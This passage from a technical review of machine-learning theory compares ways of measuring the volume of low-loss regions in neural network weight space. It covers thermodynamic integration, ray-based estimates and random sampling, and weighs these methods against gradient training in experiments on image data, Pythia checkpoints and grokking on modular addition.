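Measuring the slope at every temperature would recover the missing constant. The derivative of −log Z with respect to β is the average of nL_n, so integrating from β = 0 to β = 1 gives

F_n = −log(prior mass of the basin) + n L_n(w*) + ∫₀¹ λ-hat(β) dβ/β

Here λ-hat(β) must be estimated by sampling the whole basin under the actual prior. The formula is exact at every n and does not rely on the volume law. Physicists call this method thermodynamic integration. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) explains that it requires a continuous path of distributions starting from a reference distribution whose free energy is known.

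As an example, two basins, A and B, have equal loss and a standard normal prior in each of 1,000 directions. The curvature in every direction is 1 in A and 0.98 in B, so B is 1% wider in each direction.

| Scale nβ | Slope in A | Slope in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.5 | 44.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 250.0 | 247.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 454.5 | 453.7 | 0.8 |
| 145 | 496.6 | 496.5 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 499.5 | 0.01 |

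With n = 1,000, the usual temperature corresponds to the row for 145, where the slopes differ by about one part in 7,000. But over the full range of temperatures the difference adds up to 10.1 units of free energy, which gives odds of about 24,000 to 1 in favour of B. Nearly all of that difference comes from temperatures that a standard λ-hat measurement does not use.

Those temperatures are also the hardest to use in a real network, because as β falls, the samples spread out of the basin and describe a mixture of solutions. A localising term keeps them in place and provides a reference with a known free energy, a Gaussian around w*. However, the result then applies to that Gaussian and needs a further correction to apply to the actual prior. Every temperature also needs its own long chain. To determine which of two closely matched solutions has the lower free energy, the total error must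 be less than about one unit. If λ-hat is around a million and the integral covers ten units of log β, the integral must be accurate to about one part in ten million.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, suggest that their volume estimates could be checked in future work with thermodynamic integration, which is slower but might be more accurate.

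### Measuring volume along random rays

Ronny Huang and colleagues introduced a more direct method in 2020, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. Starting from the trained network, they choose a random direction and move the weights along it until the loss reaches a cutoff, then record the distance r. After many directions, the volume estimate is

V ≈ (volume of the unit ball in d dimensions) × (average of r^d)

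*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) summarises the main result of Huang and colleagues, who compared ordinary networks with "poisoned" ones trained to fit the same data but also to give wrong answers on extra examples. The poisoned networks generalised badly and occupied much smaller volumes than the ordinary ones, both on a two-dimensional "swiss roll" dataset and on photographs of house numbers.

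The method measures only the part of the region that straight lines from w* can reach without crossing the cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose adapted it by replacing plain volume, which is often infinite, with probability under the distribution used to initialise the weights. In their handwritten-digit data, for example, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the output.

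They also replaced the loss cutoff with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the changed and original networks. Their "local volume" is the probability that a network drawn at random from the initial distribution lies near the trained network and behaves almost identically to it. It is related to V(ε) but leaves out nearby networks with equally low loss and different predictions.

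### Why most rays fall short

If r is the distance to the region's boundary along a random ray, the average of r^d is an unbiased estimate of the region's volume, up to a constant factor, but for networks of ordinary size almost every estimate is far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with radius 1 in half of its d directions and 10 in the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, √10 ≈ 3.16. A random ray has a component in every direction, so it reaches the boundary early because of the narrow ones. Its squared length is typically the harmonic mean of the squared radii, 1.98, so r is about 1.41 rather than 3.16.

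The ratio of 3.16 to 1.41 is raised to the power d. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical ray understates the volume by a factor of 10^352. In 30 million dimensions, the error is about ten million orders of magnitude. Rays along the wide directions would correct the average, but they are too rare to find with any feasible number of samples.

The estimates are nearly always too low. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overstating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^(−m). Each estimate is therefore in effect a lower bound, and the method that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate.

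Scherlis and Belrose improve the bound by sampling wide directions more often. They multiply each random direction by a matrix, called a preconditioner, that stretches it towards directions in which the outputs change slowly. They then correct for the uneven sampling. For a perfect ellipsoid, using the inverse square root of the Hessian as the preconditioner would give the exact volume from a single ray.

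On a real network with 4,810 parameters, Scherlis and Belrose were surprised to find that using the full Hessian hardly improved their volume estimates. Using only its diagonal worked much better. So did using a running average of squared gradients that the Adam training algorithm already keeps, which makes the method practical for large networks. Even so, they do not know how far their estimates are from the true volume.

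### Overfitted networks and language-model checkpoints

The first large test used ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on the small labelled photographs of CIFAR-10. Scherlis and Belrose trained one copy normally and poisoned another, then estimated the volume of each with 1,000 rays on held-out images, at a tolerance of 0.01 nats. The poisoned network had the smaller volume with and without preconditioning. Without preconditioning, one unusually long ray dominated the normal network's estimate, so the preconditioned comparison is more reliable.

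For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because poisoning slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on the held-out images also began to diverge strongly from its performance on the poison examples. The poisoned network's final volume was also smaller when measured on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike, so in this case volume revealed overfitting that behaviour on those images did not.

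Scherlis and Belrose then measured the volume at successive training checkpoints of Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, using 20 text sequences (10,926 tokens). The volume dropped quickly at first, then shrank smoothly for the rest of training. They expected this because minus the log of the volume can serve as a description length for what the network has learned. The experiment also shows that a better model can have a much smaller volume.

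Pythia's estimated volume scaled roughly as ε^(d/2) with the tolerance ε, as in a regular model, but estimates of λ in neural networks are usually well below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference may arise because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, or because the Gaussian prior cuts off the flat directions.

The method could also produce this slope by itself, so the measured slope is weak evidence about the true volume exponent. A random ray nearly always has some component along a steep direction, so r grows like √ε even if half the directions are exactly flat. The average of r^d then scales like ε^(d/2) until the rays become long enough for the prior to limit them.

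### What the Pythia figure contains

For the fully trained Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from the initial distribution would land in the local region with probability

10^(−3.6×10⁸)

at a tolerance of 0.01 nats. In natural logarithms, minus the log probability is about 8.3 × 10⁸. The part that comes from scaling with ε is at most (d/2) log(1/ε), which for 31 million parameters is 15.5 million × 4.6, or about 7 × 10⁷. Scaling therefore accounts for at most 9% of the total, and a smaller exponent would lower that share.

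This split depends on the tolerance, just as the split between λ log n and the constant depends on the unit used to count data. If the exponent stayed at d/2 down to ε = 10^(−9), scaling would account for about 30%.

Much of the rest comes from the geometry of high-dimensional balls. A standard normal draw in 31 million dimensions typically lands about 5,600 standard deviations from the origin, so a ball around the origin with a radius of one standard deviation has a log probability of about −2.5 × 10⁸. This contribution is the same for every network with the same number of parameters, so it cancels when we compare two solutions.

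The distance of the trained weights from the centre of the initial distribution does not cancel. Rounding to 32-bit numbers hardly affects a network's behaviour, so the local region must contain at least the box of weights that round to the same stored values. If the trained weights were spread out as they were at initialisation, the region's minus log probability would therefore be at most about 18 nats per weight. The estimate is 27 nats per weight, so either the trained weights are typically more than four times larger than the initial ones, or the rays missed even the volume of this tiny box. In the first case, a large part of the estimate reflects low prior density rather than the narrowness of the region.

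The total also does not show which solution Bayesian inference or training would select, because selection depends on differences between solutions. Suppose two solutions had minus log volumes of 830,000,000 and 830,830,000, a difference of 0.1%. At a billion samples, their learning coefficients would have to differ by about 40,000 to offset this. But if the log volumes agreed to within one nat, a difference of 1/2 in the coefficients would decide the outcome. Scherlis and Belrose measured only one fully trained Pythia model, so their figure cannot distinguish these cases. It does show that the omitted part of the log volume is very large, and that small relative differences in it could matter.

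### Volume and the amount of data

Results from poisoned networks suggest that solutions with more volume generalise better. Fan and colleagues tested this by adding correctly labelled data instead of wrong labels. (Their paper is separate from the similarly titled one by Dinh and colleagues.) They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and measured the volume around each network using only a small fraction of the data. All the networks fit that small fraction well, so the comparison isolates volume.

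In most experiments, the measured region was where the average training loss stayed below 0.1, and each measurement used 500 rays. Each random step was scaled to the size of the weights in its layer to reduce the effect of rescaling. Because of this scaling, the measured volumes are not prior probabilities. Using only 50 rays gave smaller volumes, as expected, but the main trends stayed the same.

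On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks trained on 60 examples reached 67.5% test accuracy, while those trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Fan and colleagues measured both groups on the same 60 examples and found that the networks trained on less data had larger volumes. These networks also allowed longer steps by most other distance measures, including the mean and the minimum. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, training on the full dataset raised test accuracy from 19.7% to 52.8% and reduced the volume.

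The volume also shrank regularly as the training set grew. For a standard MNIST network, the longest distance found along any ray was proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data therefore shortened this distance by about a third and, because the network has about 235,000 parameters, reduced the estimated volume by a factor of roughly 10^43,000. The exponent depends on the method, and was −0.26 with a loss cutoff of 0.01 and −0.09 without the scaling by layer.

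These results change how we should read the poisoning experiments. Fitting extra examples shrinks the volume whether their labels are right or wrong, although wrong labels shrank it more than the same number of correct ones. A small volume is therefore evidence that a network satisfies many constraints, but not that those constraints reflect a real pattern.

Among networks trained on the same data, those with larger volumes tended to generalise better. Smaller batches and a training method that searches for flat regions both gave larger volumes and higher test accuracy on average. Volume can therefore be informative when comparing networks trained on the same data, but it can mislead if their training data differ.

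Fan and colleagues explain the benefit of more data by its effect on the loss landscape. With 60 examples, solutions that generalise well exist but have small basins, and training finds solutions with larger basins that generalise less well. Adding data raises the loss of these until they no longer count as solutions, and the ones that generalise well then have the largest basins left.

This competition differs from the one between volume and the learning coefficient because the large solutions, though they fit 60 examples, have higher loss on the true distribution, and that difference contributes a term to the free energy that grows in proportion to n. Fan and colleagues did not estimate λ for either group, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether a solution with a larger coefficient was favoured because of its volume. Volume below a fixed loss cutoff also differs from posterior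 weight, which decreases as the total loss increases. A loss of 0.1 per example adds up to 6 nats on 60 examples but 6,000 nats on 60,000.

The swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97 did not follow the main pattern, because training sometimes found solutions with less volume than those from larger datasets. In the arithmetic task, the networks also showed grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs on the same training set barely changed the training loss, but the measured volume fell steadily as test accuracy rose.

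Fan and colleagues suggest that training might still favour small solutions if there are many of them. Ray-based estimates measure the region around one trained network, but an algorithm's posterior probability is the sum over every region that implements it, including those that differ only in the order of the hidden units. If one algorithm has many more such regions than another, comparing one region of each can give the wrong ranking.

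## Random sampling compared with gradient training

Random sampling counts every region of parameter space that implements a solution, not just the one around a trained network. The simplest method is to draw weights from the prior until a network fits the training data. Because no optimiser is involved, the probability of finding a particular solution depends only on its volume. If these networks generalise as well as trained ones, the architecture and the prior are enough to explain generalisation, and gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find a fit.

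### Two forms of the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is the claim that training finds solutions that generalise mainly because they fill more of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong form from a weaker one. In the strong (Bayesian) form, training draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior, so the odds between two solutions depend only on their free energies.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks. SGLD, the sampler behind most estimates of λ-hat, satisfies it in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), ordinary SGD would behave like a posterior sampler at some temperature if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. However, Scherlis and Belrose find that SGD's weights inside a basin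 do not follow the Bayesian distribution where the loss curves more in some directions than in others.

The weaker form therefore applies only between basins. The probability that training ends in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the basin around it, whatever happens inside the basin. On this view, random initialisation starts runs in each basin in proportion to its prior probability, and the optimiser only has to lower the loss without favouring some basins over others.

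Most experiments test the more direct claim that networks that generalise well make up most of the volume of networks that fit the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define the hypothesis this way in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, and point out that Scherlis and Belrose, like Fan and colleagues, instead study the volume of individual basins of low training loss.

### How often SGD finds each function

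Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested something close to the strong form. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this a million times, each time from new random weights, and stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors. They recorded the labels each network gave to 100 test images and treated each pattern of labels as one function. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, such patterns.

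To estimate the Bayesian probabilities, Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process, which describes the random functions computed by an infinitely wide network. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two probabilities of a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. They found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

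They concluded that the bias towards good solutions is present before training and that the optimiser has only second-order effects. Those effects can still matter in practice. With the Adam optimiser, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, with the same prior and data.

The figure of 10^30 makes the agreement look more striking than it is. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one factor per image. If both methods tend to misclassify the same few images, they will automatically give similar probabilities to the same functions. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, add that the Gaussian process requires infinite width and so does not describe practical networks.

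The match also became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, and much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. With those labels, SGD's error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

Mingard and colleagues explain this by comparing a function's volume with its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If two functions' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the one with the larger volume should also have the larger basin. Other influences on training can decide which function it reaches if the volumes are similar. Two solutions have similar posterior weights near their crossover sample size by definition, so this argument is no reason to expect training to follow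 the posterior there.

### Guess and Check

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more direct test, called Guess and Check, that doesn't need a Gaussian process. It draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The resulting network is a sample from the prior, conditioned on a perfect fit.

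Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to separate two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 with between 2 and 32 training examples. This network can fit the training examples perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but they reported that random sampling achieved test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

That result depends on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. They normalised the weights in each layer, recomputed the training loss, and compared only networks whose losses fell in the same narrow range. Their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, acknowledge that SGD would do far better without this restriction, because most networks found by Guess and Check have higher losses. For larger training sets, they switched to searches that improve a network step by step without gradients. These also generalised about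 as well as SGD, but they note that such searches do not test the volume hypothesis directly.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNet models, trained to separate the digits 0 and 7 from 16 examples.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights uniform on [−1, 1] | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The original experiments started SGD from the same wide range of weights that Guess and Check used. Weights of that size produce very large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some examples. Standard initialisation avoids this by scaling the weights to the size of each layer. This scaling makes no difference to Guess and Check, because rescaling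 a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fit the training data perfectly. Further training improved almost all of them. So in this setting the best solutions occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, but SGD still reaches them.

They then varied the architecture, using LeNet, fully connected networks and small residual networks. Wider networks generalised better under SGD, but width barely changed the accuracy of Guess and Check or its chance of finding a fit. Adding depth lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check, while the accuracy of SGD either did not improve or fell. Chiang and colleagues had reported that Guess and Check improves with width. Peleg and Hein attribute that result to how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss, which does not allow comparisons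 between widths, and a different normalisation reversed the trend.

All these experiments use very small training sets, because the expected number of random guesses needed to fit the labels grows exponentially with the number of examples. Random labels match 16 examples from two classes with probability 1 in 65,536, and 32 examples with probability about 1 in 4 billion. For 30 examples from ten classes, the probability is 1 in 10^30.

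### Counting binary networks by accuracy

Pakman and colleagues reached larger training sets by estimating the volumes instead of sampling at random until a network fit the data. They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, and volume is a count of settings. Their central quantity is the joint density of states, g(A, Q), which is the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Its sum over all pairs (A, Q) is 2^N.

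A network fits all D training examples when A, the number it answers correctly, equals D. Among these networks, g peaks at a test accuracy that Pakman and colleagues call Q* and falls steeply on both sides. A network drawn at random from them would therefore almost certainly have a test accuracy close to Q*. The volume hypothesis predicts that Q* is about as high as the test accuracy of networks trained with gradients.

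They estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. The algorithm starts from a uniform guess for g and takes a random walk through the weight settings. At each step it flips a few weights, computes the new accuracies A' and Q', and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A', Q'))

The algorithm always accepts a move to a rarer pair of accuracies and usually rejects one to a much more common pair. After each step, it multiplies its estimate of g at the current pair by a factor f, which makes a return to that pair less likely. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the estimates have roughly the right ratios. The algorithm then replaces f with its square root and resets the visit counts, which makes later corrections smaller. Pakman and colleagues began with log f = 1 and stopped once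 log f had fallen to 2^(−17).

A single walk would take too long to cover the whole range of accuracies, so the replica exchange version uses several walks, each covering a small range that overlaps with its neighbours. Pairs of walks occasionally swap networks. Afterwards, the overlaps make it possible to join the separate estimates into one curve. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once, each on its own graphics processor. The longest runs took almost a billion steps per walk and 645 hours.

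The experiments used three networks with ten output classes. The base network had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and about 76,000 weights. The deeper network had a second convolutional layer and only slightly more weights, and the wider one had 128 hidden units and about 152,000 weights. Each dataset contained 30, 300 or 600 examples of either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing, with equal numbers from each class.

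For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that lets gradient training work with binary weights. They used both full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, and SGD with small batches.

### The gap at 30, 300 and 600 examples

Averaged over the three networks, the test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Training examples | Random sampling (Q*) | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
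|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 29.6% | 57.8% | 53.4% |
| MNIST | 300 | 68.6% | 82.0% | 79.6% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 32.5% | 57.9% | 55.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 61.9% | 75.6% | 71.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.0% | 75.7% | 76.0% |

Gradient training was more accurate than random sampling in every case, but its advantage generally shrank with more data. For the base network on MNIST, full-batch gradient descent led by 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples, 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. The gap shrank from 30 to 300 examples in all twelve combinations of three networks, two datasets and two training methods. From 300 to 600 examples, it shrank in eight and grew in four, three of which involved the deeper network. None of the increases was larger than the reported spread of the trained networks' accuracies.

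Pakman and colleagues use this trend to reconcile earlier results that seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein found a clear advantage for SGD with at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026), who sampled networks with methods from molecular dynamics, used much larger training sets. In many of their tasks, the typical network with low training loss generalised at least as well as a carefully tuned SGD network, although in one task the typical network's advantage disappeared at large widths. An earlier paper, Zhang's *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), also favoured the volume hypothesis. Zhang used Wang–Landau sampling on a small network that learned a spiral pattern, and the typical network without training errors had very high test accuracy.

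Dataset size is a plausible explanation, and it is consistent with the near-equality that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images. But these experiments also differ in task, architecture and sampling method, and no one has yet followed a single network from a large gap to none. At 600 examples, the gaps in Pakman and colleagues' experiments were still between 5 and 14 points.

The trend also depends on how we measure the advantage. A difference in accuracy must shrink as both methods approach 100%, so the ratio of their errors is a useful check. With 30 examples, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.0 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage shrank only on that dataset. On both datasets, random sampling with 600 examples was less accurate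 than gradient descent with 300.

As the amount of data grew, the peak of the density became sharper for every network and dataset, so the networks that fit the data became more alike in test accuracy. This result does not depend on the comparison with training.

### Why more data helps random sampling

A network with test error e fits n independent examples with probability (1 − e)^n. Each new example therefore removes a larger share of the poor networks than of the good ones. Suppose that networks with 30% error have 10^20 times the prior volume of networks with 5% error. After n examples, the expected ratio is

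10^20 × (0.70/0.95)^n

With 30 examples, the poor networks still lead by about 10^16 to 1. The order reverses at about 151 examples, and with 300 the good networks lead by about 10^20 to 1. A modest increase in data can thus change the typical fitting network from poor to good, even though the prior stays the same.

Pakman and colleagues describe a related argument from learning theory. If a random draw computes the target function with probability p, Guess and Check needs at most about 1/p draws on average. It then behaves as if choosing from a list of about 1/p functions, and the number of examples it needs grows like log(1/p). They conclude that the large prior volume of simple functions is the more basic fact. Whether a network generalises well depends on data outside the training set, so in their view "volume" alone is not a fundamental explanation.

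The competing solutions here differ in loss on the true distribution, as in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, so these results do not show volume outweighing the learning coefficient λ. Sorting networks by test accuracy could reveal this effect only if the competing solutions also differed in accuracy.

### Counts have no learning coefficient

More basically, binary weights rule out a test of λ. The coefficient describes how the basin volume V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero. A binary network has finitely many weight settings, so below some positive ε the volume stops shrinking. The exponent is then zero for every solution, and the free energies of two perfect fits differ only by the log of the ratio of their numbers of settings. The experiment therefore measures volume constants but cannot compare their effect with that of λ.

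Guess and Check has the same limitation even with continuous weights, because it accepts any network that classifies every training example correctly. A network that does so with some margin still does so after a small enough change to its weights. The acceptable networks therefore fill a positive volume, and the exponent is zero again. To compare volume with λ, an experimenter would have to sample with a continuous loss and repeat this at several tolerances.

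The counts also do not show how the volume is arranged. The value of g would be the same whether 10^20 settings formed one large connected region or 10^20 isolated points. The random sampling results are therefore compatible with the ray measurements in which solutions that generalised well had small local volumes.

To save computing time, Pakman and colleagues also estimated g only for accuracies within a range of about ten percentage points around the peak. For the base network on MNIST with 300 examples, this range was 62% to 72%, while gradient descent reached 83.2%. So we know that networks as accurate as the trained ones are rarer than those at the peak, but not how much rarer.

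Equal test accuracy is weak evidence that sampling and training find the same algorithm. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled from high-volume regions with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on modular arithmetic. Both groups generalised well at first. After memorising some noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, meaning they used more independent directions.

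### What theory says about width and depth

The experiments gave conflicting results about architecture. Peleg and Hein found no benefit from width under random sampling, whereas Pakman and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy for the wider network in five of six cases, and mixed effects of depth. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The network represents its answer as a product of d weight matrices, possibly with an activation function between them, where d is the depth and the width k is the inner dimension of the product.

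Guess and Check draws weight matrices at random until the loss on the measurements is below a fixed threshold. Alexander and colleagues measure generalisation by the error on directions the measurements do not cover.

Their first theorem shows that Guess and Check becomes no better than chance as the width grows, for antisymmetric activation functions such as tanh or the identity. With Gaussian weights, the probability of a good answer differs from that of a single blind draw by at most order 1/√k. This is because the product of very wide random matrices has almost independent Gaussian entries, so fitting the measured directions gives no information about the others, and low-rank matrices don't take up an unusually large share of the volume. An earlier theorem guarantees that, under suitable measurements, gradient descent from small initial weights succeeds at any width for two-layer linear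 networks. Alexander and colleagues describe this as the first proven case in which Guess and Check is worse than gradient descent.

Their second theorem shows that depth has the opposite effect. When the target has rank one, a linear network that fits the measurements generalises badly with probability at most of order 1/d. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest, so it is close to rank one before any data are used. This theorem also requires a prior that rescales the product to unit size, whereas the theorem on width does not.

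The experiments matched both predictions. With 15 measurements of a five-by-five matrix, Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth, up to the ten layers tested. Gradient descent did well throughout, although it did less well with the leaky ReLU activation, which the theorems do not cover.

The theorem on width holds the loss threshold fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas the learning coefficient applies when the width is fixed and the threshold goes to zero. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that at any given width, a small enough threshold might still make Guess and Check generalise well. Their theorem therefore describes the volume at a finite threshold and does not rank solutions by their learning coefficients.

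*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a more favourable result for random sampling. It covers ReLU networks of width W and depth D, with continuous weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data to a given precision. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the true function, the probability of a wrong prediction on new data is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

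The proof uses the fact that a large network can contain the small one in very many ways. The extra units can compute almost anything, as long as their weights into the small network stay close to zero. There are only about wWD such weights, out of about W²D in the whole network. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the bound scales with 300,000 instead of the network's roughly ten million parameters. The solutions that contain the small network therefore fill much more volume than those that fit the data in some other way and generalise badly. Earlier proofs of this kind required restricted architectures or weights from a finite set.

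The two results on width are compatible. Madhow and Wang's bound on the error grows in proportion to W, so if the dataset stays fixed while the network widens, the bound eventually exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the error. Alexander and colleagues keep the dataset fixed as they widen the network. If n grows faster than W, the bound still goes to zero.

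## Training experiments on modular addition

Researchers know which algorithms a network could learn for modular addition, which is rarely the case for image data. In this task the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 53, for example, 50 and 10 give 7. Experimenters train the network on some of the p² possible pairs (2,809 for p = 53) and test it on the rest.

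In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks often fit all the training pairs early, fail on the other pairs for a long time, and then abruptly get those right too, a pattern they called grokking. The training loss is close to zero both before and after the change, so it does little to explain it. Training might favour the generalising solution because its learning coefficient λ is smaller or because it has more volume. The time training takes to reach it could also depend on a barrier between it and the earlier solution.

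### A lookup table and a set of angles

A network can memorise, which means storing an answer for each training pair and learning nothing about the others. The generalising solution instead turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the angle for a is 2πka/p, and adding angles wraps around the circle just as modular addition wraps around at p. The network's score for a candidate answer c is roughly

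Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

summed over a few frequencies. Every term equals 1 when c is correct, and the terms partly cancel otherwise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) checked this description on networks with p = 31. A trigonometric function fitted to the training pairs alone classified every held-out pair correctly, in every run and for both learning rules in the comparison.

The change between the two solutions may be gradual. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes frequencies competing within each neuron, and the one that dominates depends on the neuron's initial weights. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, then removes the other frequencies and turns a noisy version of the angle algorithm into a clean one. Neurons can also implement the algorithm in several ways, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural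 Networks* treats as versions of one abstract procedure. If so, all of them count towards that procedure's posterior probability.

### Formulas for the learning coefficient

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Ben Cullen and colleagues, argues that during grokking a network moves from a memorising basin to a generalising basin with a smaller λ. In this account, λ determines which basin the posterior favours, and the optimiser determines when the network moves.

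Their network has K hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. Neuron j has 2p incoming weights w_j and p outgoing weights v_j, so output k is a quadratic form xᵀQ_k x with

Q_k = Σ_j v_kj w_j w_jᵀ

A weight change can affect the loss only if it changes these matrices. Multiplying w_j by α and dividing v_j by α² leaves them unchanged, so each neuron contributes at most 3p − 1 directions instead of 3p. Cullen and colleagues therefore obtain λ = ½K(3p − 1) for a typical solution in a network that is not too wide, and they use this value for the late, generalising stage.

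For the early stage, they assume the incoming weights stay at their random initial values while the outgoing weights fit the data. In this "lazy" regime, λ is between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. The table shows both results for their main experiment, where they set p = 53 and K = 1,024 and trained on 40% of the pairs (about 1,124).

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| λ, memorising, incoming weights frozen | 2,783 to 27,136 |
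| λ, generalising, typical solution | 80,896 |
| Half the number of parameters | 81,408 |
| Half the number of outputs on the training pairs | about 29,800 |

Taken literally, these figures give the generalising solution the larger coefficient, which reverses the claimed order. But the two formulas describe different models, one with frozen weights and one without, so they do not rank two basins of the same network. Cullen and colleagues call the late-stage value a generic reference and note that a trained network may have only K_eff distinct active neurons. Replacing K with K_eff brings λ below 27,136 if K_eff is under about 344, and below 2,783 only if it is under about 36. This substitution may underestimate λ, since an inactive neuron can still contribute to it. For example, an inactive neuron with one input weight and one output weight has loss v²w⁴, which gives a coefficient of 1/4.

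The late-stage formula also counts directions in which the weights can move without changing the output. Each input selects one weight from the first half of w_j and one from the second, and the neuron squares their sum. Adding a constant to every weight in the first half and subtracting it from every weight in the second half therefore never changes the output. A more serious problem arises if small weight changes can adjust every training output independently, which is plausible with 162,816 weights and about 59,600 outputs. In that case, λ for the training loss is half the number of outputs for every such solution, whether it memorises or generalises, and the solutions could differ only in the volume constant C. The generalising solution can have a smaller λ only if its structure, such as a few frequencies that many neurons share, prevents these independent adjustments. A formula for typical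 solutions cannot show that the structure has this effect.

Cullen and colleagues do not compute C. In their proof for a linearised network, they write the basin's weight as C n^(−r/2), where r is the number of directions that affect the loss. The proof includes the factors needed to compute C, which are the prior density along the flat directions and the determinant of the curvature, but they then absorb C into a bounded remainder. In a network of this size, C could easily matter. If one basin were on average 4% wider per weight, its log volume would be larger by about 6,400, enough at n = 1,124 to offset a difference of about 900 in λ.

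### What λ-hat shows during grokking

Cullen and colleagues also tracked λ-hat, the sampling estimate of the slope around a trained network, over 100 training runs. It rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, although it was computed from only the training data. Until the end of the transition, an estimate of total curvature followed nearly the same path. Afterwards λ-hat kept falling while the curvature rose. More curvature tends to make a basin smaller, so a falling λ-hat does not show that the basin's volume grew.

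The sampler's settings also limit what λ-hat can measure. With an effective sample size nβ of 30 and a localising strength γ of 5, a direction needs a curvature of 1/6 to reach half of its full contribution, so the estimate mostly counts fairly steep directions. Changing γ or the sampler's step size shifted the estimate by orders of magnitude, which is why Cullen and colleagues compare only estimates made with identical settings.

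For fully trained networks, λ-hat grew linearly with both p and K, which the paper presents as support for the late-stage formula. The number of parameters, 3pK, also grows linearly with both, so this test cannot distinguish the formula from a parameter count.

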